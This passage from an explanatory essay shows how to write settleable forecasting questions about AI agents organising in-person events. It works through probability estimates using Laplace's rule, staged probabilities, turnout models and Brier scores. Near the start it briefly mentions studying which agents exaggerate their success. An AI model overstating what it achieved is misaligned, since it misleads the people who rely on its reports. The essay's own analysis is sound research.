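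The record also includes no human organisers who attempted the same goals under the same conditions. If a newcomer to San Francisco had an email account but no phone or money, and worked two hours a day to bring 100 people to hear an unknown story, fewer than 23 might have come. For the showcase, a fair comparison would give a novice organiser the same five days' notice, the same $1,000 and the same help from Schiavo, and repeat the exercise several times because attendance varies so much.

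Outside researchers could learn more about who helped without running another event. AI Village now offers them more than a year of transcripts and suggests studying which agents exaggerate their success the most. They could also use the transcripts to count human interventions, including small ones that no summary mentions.

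## Writing a forecasting question that can be settled

Two people can agree on every fact about the story event of June 2025 and still disagree about whether it shows that an AI can organise an event. AI Village calls it the first AI-organised event, but the goal was to gather 100 people, and 23 came. The verdict depends on details that "Can an AI organise an event?" leaves open:

| If success requires | Verdict on the 2025 event |
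|---|---|
| an event that agents planned and people attended | Yes |
| 100 guests | No |
| 25 guests | Unclear, since counts range from 23 to about 25 |
| a host whom the agents found | Yes, through a tweet |
| a place that the agents found without help | No, staff told them to use a park |
| guests who came because of the agents | Unclear, since the host knew many of them |

It is also unclear who the organiser was. Schiavo, who read the story aloud, tried to make clear to the guests that she was just the facilitator. That would make the agents the organisers, though Adam Binksmith, who ended their search for a venue, might count as one too.

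A forecaster who gave this question 30% and one who gave it 90% could both claim to have been right. Forecasters can prevent this by agreeing, before the attempt, on resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no.

### Ability, attempts and reliability

"Can an agent do this?" may mean that some agent would succeed under good conditions, and a single well-documented success is enough to show that. "Will an agent do this by June?" also depends on whether somebody pays for an attempt and publishes the result. If an attempt would succeed four times in five, but there is only a 25% chance that anyone makes one and reports it, the probability of a yes is 20%. Treating that 20% as a measure of the agent's ability would greatly understate it. Settling "Can agents be relied on to do this?" requires a series of attempts listed in advance, so that failures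 can't be left out.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the pace of AI progress, predicted in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including finding a date and keeping track of replies. She was about 80% confident in each of five such predictions. A later review called the party result unclear, because agents might manage it only with more set-up and computing than anyone wants to pay for. A question about whether agents can organise the party could therefore resolve yes even if nobody has them try.

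The same review expressed much more confidence that agents could not yet organise a typical wedding with 100 guests, since news of the first one would have spread. That is a fair argument for weddings, where there is money to be made and the first success would attract attention, but news of a birthday party organised by an agent might not spread.

### What the rules have to cover

A usable question specifies the system, the goal and its threshold, the deadline, the budget, the roles people may play, a cap on interventions, the evidence, who decides the outcome, and how the question resolves if nobody tries. Few existing questions cover all of these. One question that covers several grew out of a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to replace the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, with a business test. As Fortune (2023) describes it,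 an AI would have to turn $100,000 into $1 million by devising a product, finding manufacturers and selling it online. The goal is partly offline because somebody has to make and ship the goods.

*Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, turns the proposal into rules. The AI may hire a designer, but it must decide whether the design is good enough, or at least approve how that decision is made. The system's owners may do whatever the law requires a human to do. Under the same rules, a person could sign the rental contract for an event but not choose the venue.

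The market's other rules are looser. Its title gives the time limit as "a few months", but its criteria allow 12 months. The criteria require "minimal human intervention" but set no numerical limit, and they accept a credible company blog post as evidence, although a company has an incentive to present its agent as independent. Suleyman's own wording has also changed. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, quotes a version from January 2026 with no product, retail site or time limit, which an agent could pass by making one lucky investment.

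Naming the system's operator or team is safer than naming the model. A question about an event organised by Claude Fable 5 would have been hard to settle, because the model became unavailable the day before the showcase. The budget rule also has to be clear about whether it includes the cost of running the agents. The showcase had $1,000 to spend, while the Village cost around $10,000 a month.

A question about attendance needs to specify whose count will be used. On Manifold's *We will see a 100k person anti-AI protest before 2030*, a trader asked whether the low, middle or high estimate would settle the question, and said that organisers often claim up to three times the real turnout. Counts of small events have smaller errors, but an error of one or two people can change the result if the threshold is 25.

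Deciding how much help the agents had takes judgement, so the question should name the judges. Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* has three judges, agreed in advance, who will assess how much of the work on each of 20 research papers an agent did alone. The question's author has bet $1,000 on the outcome and trades in the market, but has promised to follow the judges' votes. Judges also help when reading the rules literally would give the wrong result. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes bettors who correctly predict an event but lose on a technicality.

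If nobody attempts the goal, the question can be annulled, meaning cancelled without a result, so that the forecast is about whether an attempt would succeed rather than whether anyone would make one. Missing evidence is harder to handle. Nobody published the attendance at the Devoe Park cleanup, so a rule that counts missing evidence as failure might have recorded a success as a no. But annulling in such cases would let an operator hide a failure by not reporting it. If the operator has agreed beforehand to report the result, a missing report should count as a no.

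### A vague question rewritten

A forecaster could replace "Can an AI organise an event?" with a narrower question: "If AI Digest asks its agents to organise an in-person event between 1 January and 31 March 2027, will at least 20 guests attend?"

1. The question covers the first such goal in that period. AI Digest may add, remove or replace models.
2. The event must be open to the public and take place within 45 days of the message that sets the goal.
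3. At least 20 guests must be present at the same time. Hosts, helpers, camera operators, AI Digest's staff and anyone paid to attend don't count.
4. The agents may spend up to $1,000, excluding the cost of running them.
5. AI Digest may assign one helper at the start. That person and anyone the agents recruit may sign, pay, carry, host and give advice, but the agents must choose the date, place and programme.
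6. Other people may intervene up to three times. Help with one problem on one day counts as one intervention. No intervention may choose the date, place or programme.
7. Within 14 days of the event, AI Digest must publish all messages from people to the agents and either footage or a count of guests. If counts differ and there is no footage, the lowest count by someone present decides.
8. Three named judges with no stake in the result decide by majority.
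9. The judges annul the question if AI Digest sets no such goal. If AI Digest sets one but ends it early or publishes no evidence, the answer is no.

The draft question can settle the turnout condition for the 2025 event if its dates are moved. Even if the 23 people counted included Schiavo and the person filming, 21 guests would remain. The event on 18 June also met the deadline, because AI Digest had set the goal on 15 May.

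The rule about choosing the place is ambiguous. Binksmith told the agents to pick a public park, and o3 picked Dolores Park, so one judge could say that the agent chose the place and another that Binksmith did. The sixth rule should therefore forbid interventions that "choose or restrict" the date, place or programme, which would make the answer no. The cap on interventions also makes the answer no. There were at least four, because in addition to Binksmith's instruction, viewers reported a broken sign-up form, taught the agents to paste links and coached them through website checks.

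The 2026 showcase also resolves to no, but because only 15 guests came. How much help the agents had is harder to judge. Schiavo's work is allowed because AI Digest assigned her at the start. The newsletter that brought in sign-ups looks like an intervention, but the agents may have arranged it, since GPT-5.5 had drafted a blurb for it. According to AI Digest, staff also gave the agents web hosting and databases on the third day, and during the show a helper called george reminded them to use the speech command. That could be two interventions or three, or more if setting up a new chat room for the show counts. The question should also include a rule on whether new tools count as interventions.

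The same rules give a "no" whether an event has too few guests or has enough guests but too much help. Anyone who later uses these results as a track record therefore needs the reasons as well as the verdicts. Asking the question with thresholds of 10, 20, 40 and 80 guests would also help, because forecasters could show whether they expect a near miss or almost no guests. The judges would need hardly any extra time.

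### How often questions go wrong

Even carefully written questions fail at a measurable rate. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system of language models that research and write questions. In autumn 2025 it drafted 14,073 questions about the following months. Model-based checks then removed those that looked dull, ambiguous or hard to settle, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed.

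Expert forecasters rejected 8.1% of a sample of 149 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and found another 16.8% trivial or uninteresting. In January 2026, an expert carefully settled 100 questions by hand and had to annul three, from which the researchers estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%. The historical annulment rate on Metaculus, a forecasting website where people write the questions, is about 8%. The automated system for settling questions made four errors on the same 100, an estimated error rate of 4.9%. It reversed two answers and failed to annul two questions.

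The comparison with Metaculus is less impressive than it looks, because only 100 questions were checked and the true annulment rate could plausibly be as high as 8.4%. The questions also ran for three months at most, whereas some Metaculus questions stay open for years, which gives more time for a data source to vanish or a definition to become outdated. All three annulled questions failed because the data meant to settle them wasn't available.

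Questions about offline goals will probably do worse than these. Many of the 1,499 concerned regulations, markets, court cases and storms, for which official records exist, but Bosse and colleagues still found it hard to confirm that something obscure had not happened. Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro wrongly settled a question about additions to a US sanctions list because they found no news of additions and took that to mean there were none. A lack of news is even weaker evidence that 20 people did not meet in a park.

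Web pages can also change before a question is settled. To settle whether a US government website had listed certain grants within a set period, Gemini relied on the current page and its "last updated" date. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes found archived copies from the right dates. Whoever writes a question about an agent's event should save the invitation page and the sign-up count throughout the project. Settling a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, but reading a month of agents' messages to find interventions would take far longer.

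About 29% of the 1,499 questions resolved yes, close to the usual share on Metaculus. Questions about whether a large institution would, within three months, do what it had announced nearly always resolved no. That is a good reason for caution whenever a goal depends on a city department, although a small operator can move faster, as the six-day showcase demonstrated.

### Forecasts already on record

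Very few public forecasts are about goals that need people to act offline, and none of those below has produced a clear result on whether an agent can get people to act.

| Forecast | Deadline | Probability or date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's test, on Metaculus | End of 2029 | 12% to 17.8% | Open |
| Suleyman's test, on Manifold | August 2026 | 15% | Deadline passed, no known success |
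| A $1 billion company openly run by an AI | None | August 2050 | Open |
| A child's birthday party | End of 2026 | About 80% | Unclear at a later review |
| The 2025 story event | 18 June 2025 | "21%", meaning uncertain | 23 guests |

Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024) opened on 26 April 2024. The forecast was 16.3% (range 3–30%) with 57 forecasters and 17.8% (range 8–61%) with 58. It had fallen to 12% with 62 forecasters, according to a list on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). That page's main question, about a long-standing bet on the conversational Turing test, stood at 85%. Forecasters evidently thought the $1 million test much harder to pass by 2030, but the difference may partly reflect doubt that anyone would give an agent $100,000 and publish the accounts. Andon Labs has since done roughly that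 with its shop, which had made no profit by September 2026.

Metaculus also has a series of 74 questions called *AI Demonstrations*, about AI systems performing real-world feats that take intelligence and practical skill. A practical feat needn't involve persuading anyone, so a question can fit the series without testing whether an AI can get people to act offline. One question in the series, *When will an AI program be better than humans*, was about making forecasts on Metaculus. It drew 185 forecasters but still ended without a result because Metaculus annulled it.

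The date for an AI chief executive comes from only 18 Metaculus forecasters, who answered will_aldred's question *When will the first company with a market cap* (2024). That date depends on what companies admit and what their boards and the law allow, as well as on what an agent can do. Expert surveys have mostly asked about other topics. The forecasting organisation Sage ran the survey in which Cotra registered her predictions for 2025, which included questions about benchmark scores.

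The 21% comes from AI Village's account of the day of the 2025 event, when Gemini 2.5 Pro looked up "attendance predictions (21% of 100 people)" and Claude Opus 4 also checked the predictions. AI Village doesn't say who made them. The figure most likely means a 21% chance that 100 people would come, perhaps from a prediction market. If so, the forecast was that fewer would probably come, and fewer did, which is weak evidence that 21% was a good estimate. The figure could also mean an expected turnout of 21% of the target. That would be 21 guests, two fewer than came, and would fit the 20 to 25 people that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had told Schiavo to expect the day before. Nobody can score the forecast without its original wording.

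## Estimating the probability from the record

Suppose that on 4 January 2027 an operator like AI Digest asks a team of agents to hold a public event in San Francisco with at least 50 guests by 31 March. The agents have email, a phone line and $2,000. The operator approves payments and messages, but the agents must find and ask everyone else who helps. The operator therefore can't assign an organiser or mention the event in its newsletter. If the operator never sets the goal, the judges annul the question.

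The record supports a probability of roughly 18%, though anything from 5% to 35% would be defensible. Most of the uncertainty is about the guests rather than the arrangements.

### A base rate from very few cases

A base rate is the share of comparable past attempts that succeeded. The two AI Village events drew 23 and 15 guests. Neither reached 50, so the base rate for reaching 50 is zero. Two failures are far too few to show that the next event can't succeed, which is what a rate of zero would mean if taken literally.

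Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. After s successes in n attempts, it gives the next attempt a probability of

(s + 1) / (n + 2),

as if the record contained one extra success and one extra failure. The formula follows from assuming, before the first attempt, that every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely, and then giving more weight to the rates that fit the record better. For none of two it gives 1/4, or 25%.

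The two imaginary cases hardly matter when the record is long. Bosse and colleagues used the same assumption to estimate their annulment rate, and it turned 3 cases in 100 into 4/102, or 3.9%. But if there are only two real events, the imaginary cases make up half the data, and the same calculation gives a 90% chance that the true success rate is between 2% and 63%.

The choice of comparable cases matters as much as the formula. One candidate is a summer party in San Francisco with 20 guests, described in *Our AI threw its own party* by GatherMind, a company that sells event planning by AI. The AI reportedly found and booked a gallery, hired eight vendors and managed the guest list in 22 days. The page is an advertisement and nobody independent has confirmed it, but a company has little reason to understate its attendance. The Devoe Park cleanup can also be included, since only ten people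 had signed up and attendance was almost certainly below 50.

| Comparable cases | Successes | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Village events that took place at all | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| Village events with at least 20 guests | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Village events with at least 50 guests | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| The same, plus Devoe Park and GatherMind's party | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| Village events with at least 50 guests as a target and no unarranged help | 0 of 0 | 50% |

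The last row matches the question most closely but is the least useful. Both Village events had help that the agents hadn't arranged, so neither counts. With no cases to use, the rule gives 50%, which reflects only a lack of evidence. The first row has a perfect record, but it is for an easier question.

Missing attendance figures can also change the estimate considerably. The April 2026 meetup in Manchester, which was free and required registration, clearly belongs on the list. If at least 50 people came, adding it to the two Village events makes one success in three, and the rule gives 40%. If fewer came, the rule gives 20%. Even a high count would be imperfect evidence, because Semafor reports that three humans oversaw the agents. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* also mentions an "encore picnic" after the 2025 story event, but gives no attendance figure.

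Laplace's rule also ignores how close the failures came to success. It would give the same 25% if the two events had drawn 49 and 48 guests. Since they actually drew fewer than half of the 50 required, a starting point nearer 17% than 25% seems fair.

### Multiplying the stages

Another way to reach a probability is to divide the goal into stages and estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded:

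P(success) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B) × …

An agent can be good at every stage of a project and still fail about half the time. If it has a 0.9 chance of completing each of six stages, its chance of completing all six is 0.9⁶, or 0.53. At 0.95 per stage, the chance is 0.74.

The probability of B must be estimated given A, because success at one stage is evidence about the next. An agent that has booked a venue has shown that it can deal with strangers, so it is more likely than the average agent to find a host. A forecaster who multiplies average success rates instead will usually get a number that is too low. Splitting the work into too many stages causes a similar error. If a forecaster splits six stages into twelve and still assigns 0.95 to each, the product drops from 0.74 to 0.54, although the event is the same.

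Each stage must also be necessary. The agents of 2025 never booked a venue and held their event in a park instead. A forecaster who had treated a booking as essential would have given the event almost no chance of taking place.

### What a second attempt is worth

Agents can often retry a failed stage. GatherMind, for example, says that three photographers cancelled and that its AI rebooked each time, moving to a different booking platform after the third cancellation. If a stage has a 0.6 chance of success and the agent can make two independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4², or 0.84.

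Changing platforms was sensible because repeated attempts often fail for the same reason. Suppose the stage still has a 0.6 chance of success, but half of the failures have a cause that would ruin every attempt, such as a wrong address on all the invitations. The chance that no such cause exists is then 0.8, and in that case a single attempt has a 0.75 chance of working. The probability that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 0.8 × (1 − 0.25²) = 0.75, compared with 0.84 if the attempts were independent.

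The obstacles in the 2025 venue search were of this kind. According to AI Digest, the agents approached the city's public library, a recreation centre, an event floor in Salesforce Tower and a space run by LinkedIn. These venues required permits or non-profit status, or couldn't fit the agents' dates. The team did not have non-profit status, so asking more venues that required it would not have helped.

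Laplace's rule can show how much this matters. The agents emailed venues eight times and got no usable offer, so the rule gives a ninth email a 1 in 10 chance. If 20 further emails each had an independent 10% chance, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. But the 10% is itself a guess, and each refusal should lower it, to 1 in 11 after the ninth email, 1 in 12 after the tenth, and so on. The chance that all 20 fail is then

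9/10 × 10/11 × … × 28/29 = 9/29,

or 31%, which leaves a 69% chance of finding a venue. The agents in the worked forecast should do better than that, because they have a phone, some money and newer models.

Fixed dates limit retries too. If a stage has a 0.6 chance of success on each attempt, certain time for a second attempt raises the overall chance to 0.84, but a 50% chance of having that time raises it only to 0.72. If a city department requires three to four weeks' notice, as San Francisco's did for the park cleanup, twelve weeks allow perhaps three applications in sequence, or more if the agents apply to several places at once.

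### How many sign-ups make 50 guests

Turnout at the June 2026 event was 21% of sign-ups at most. If N people sign up and each independently comes with probability p, the number of guests follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of at least 50 is

P(X ≥ 50) = Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 50 to N.

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from N. At a turnout of 21%, the agents would need about 240 sign-ups for a 50% chance of at least 50 guests, and about 280 for a 90% chance.

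Events organised by people usually have far lower no-show rates than the agents' event did. PheedLoop's *Event Data Lab Report #05* (2026), from a company that sells event software, covers more than 1,070 events with check-in records. The median no-show rate was 28% for free events and 37% for free events expecting fewer than 50 people. PheedLoop left out events with very low attendance and counted speakers among those expected, so the rate for an ordinary free meetup is probably somewhat higher. Still, almost four fifths of the people expected at the agents' event did not attend, and only 22% of PheedLoop's free events had a no-show rate above half.

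Smaller sources give fairly similar figures. When CREDS, a British research programme on energy demand, held two free events in 2023, 37 of 112 registered people stayed away in Edinburgh and 73 of 146 in London. *Can patients be trained to expect shared decision making in clinical consultations?* reports that 27% of the 123 people registered for a series of free-standing workshops in public libraries did not attend. *De-Virtualizing Social Events* (2013) asked people about invitations they had received, mostly through Facebook, and found that they did not attend 17 of the 43 events they had accepted. That last figure relies on the memories of only 15 people.

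| Share of sign-ups who come | Sign-ups for even odds of 50 guests | Sign-ups for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 21% (agents' event, June 2026) | 237 | 277 |
| 50% (CREDS in London) | 99 | 113 |
| 63% (median small free event) | 79 | 88 |
| 72% (median free event) | 69 | 76 |

Collecting 240 sign-ups to be safe could overfill the venue. At an ordinary turnout of 72%, about 173 people would come to The Fold, which holds about 150.

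It is hard to say which row the next event will resemble. Many of the June sign-ups came after the operator's newsletter, whose readers may live anywhere. During the event, someone called J. sent the agents greetings from Europe through their online guestbook. People the agents find in San Francisco should be more likely to come than distant supporters. An agent could also charge a small entry fee, since PheedLoop's small paid events lost only 17% of their sign-ups. But a fee would deter some people from signing up, and those who pay may already have been keener to attend.

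The binomial model also leaves out people who come without signing up. The library workshops had 16 of them. The 2025 story event drew more guests than it had known sign-ups, and the host, Schiavo, knew most of the guests. A popular host can therefore bring in more people than a sign-up page, but the guests' choices are then not independent, because many would stay at home if the host cancelled.

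Turnout is harder to predict when people's decisions to attend are linked. If everyone signs up in groups of four that come together or not at all, and turnout averages 21%, an even chance of at least 50 guests still takes about 240 sign-ups, but a 90% chance takes about 330 instead of 280. Bad weather can reduce attendance across all groups at once. *Interprofessional learning for dental and pharmacy professionals* describes a 2019 training workshop in Derby that had 40 places and drew 22 people, after local flooding kept another 12 away. If there is a 10% chance of a storm that halves turnout, the chance of at least 50 guests from 280 sign-ups falls from 91% to about 82%.

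For the worked forecast, three levels of sign-ups and three turnout rates are enough:

| Sign-ups | 21% come | 50% come | 72% come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 54% | nearly 100% |
| 240 | 55% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The agents have more than twice as many days as the 2026 team had, but they have no newsletter. Reasonable weights are 40% for about 40 sign-ups, 40% for about 100 and 20% for about 240. For turnout, weights of 40% for each of the two lower rates and 20% for the highest would reflect both the poor result in June and the better record of human organisers. Weighting the nine cells this way gives a 33% chance of at least 50 guests. These weights are judgements, and other forecasters can replace them with their own.

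### Putting the stages together

The other stages get higher probabilities because the record for them is better. The low and high columns give the estimates a pessimist and an optimist could defend.

| Stage, given the ones before it | Low | Central | High | What would improve it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan that fits the date and budget | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | Better models |
| A venue, with someone to sign for it | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | Access and money |
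| A host and helpers who turn up | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Public trust |
| Correct invitations and a working form | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | Better models |
| No rescue by people the agents didn't ask | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Better models, a strict operator |
| At least 50 guests | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.45 | Publicity and public trust |
| All six | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.35 | |

The central estimate of 18% is close to the 17% from Laplace's rule for the four comparable events. This is only mildly reassuring, because both figures rely heavily on the same two events in San Francisco. It is unlikely that every stage is at its low value, but less unlikely than if the stages were independent, because an agent that writes a poor plan will probably also write poor invitations.

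The forecast depends most on the assumed number of sign-ups the agents can get without the operator's mailing list. The low and high values for guests come from changing only the weights on the sign-up numbers, to 70/25/5 and 25/40/35. The overall forecast would rise to 45% if 240 sign-ups were certain, and would be close to zero if the agents could get only 40, unless a host brought a crowd. Turnout matters almost as much, but a forecaster can't observe it until the night, whereas sign-ups arrive week by week. Someone who sees 30 sign-ups in mid-March should lower the forecast sharply, however good the agents' documents are.

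### How much to add for better models

Forecasters disagree more if the attempt takes place a year later, in early 2028. One forecaster might extrapolate time horizons, which would grow about tenfold in a year at their recent pace. On METR's curve, a horizon about five times longer raises a model's chance of completing a task from 50% to about 80%, or from odds of 1:1 to 4:1. A tenfold increase multiplies the odds by about 7.3. Applying that multiplier to the whole forecast raises it from 18% to 62%.

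A second forecaster might leave the 18% unchanged, because the Village event with newer models drew fewer people. That is weak evidence, but it does not support the first forecaster's jump.

Applying the trend stage by stage is more convincing than either. The same multiplier would raise the probabilities for the plan and the invitations from 0.95 to 0.99, and the probability of managing without rescue from 0.80 to 0.97. If nothing else changes, the forecast becomes 24%. Even if an agent never failed at the first five stages, its chance of success would be at most 33%, the chance of getting 50 guests.

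So the forecasters disagree mainly about whether better models attract more guests. Better models might attract more by choosing a more original programme or finding groups that already meet and would like a speaker. If that raised the probability of the last stage to 0.40, the forecast for 2028 would be about 29%. But people may tire of invitations from agents. A law or a venue chain's new policy could raise or lower the probability of the second stage within weeks. A forecast between 25% and 30% looks reasonable for 2028, with a wider range than for 2027.

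### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. It is the square of the difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, where o is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

(p − o)²

Lower scores are better, and forecasters average them over many questions. An 18% forecast scores 0.03 if the event falls short and 0.67 if 50 guests come. The extrapolating forecaster's 62% would score 0.38 and 0.14 for the same two outcomes. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest, because they get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

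On the questions from Bosse and colleagues' system, a forecaster who always answered 29%, the share that resolved yes, would have scored about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro did better, at 0.134, as did GPT-5 at 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.179. On a subset of the questions, breaking each one into sub-questions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. This modestly supports working in stages, though some of the gain may have come from the extra research.

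One event can't show whether a forecast of 18% or 62% was right, since even an 18% chance means success about once in six attempts. If 18% is correct, the forecaster who gave it has about a 96% chance of a better average score than the other after eight comparable events. Telling 18% from 24% with similar confidence would take more than 400 events. Forecasters can learn more from each event by also predicting the number of sign-ups and whether the agents will book a venue by a certain week. These outcomes are linked, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate events, but they show which stage a forecaster misjudged.
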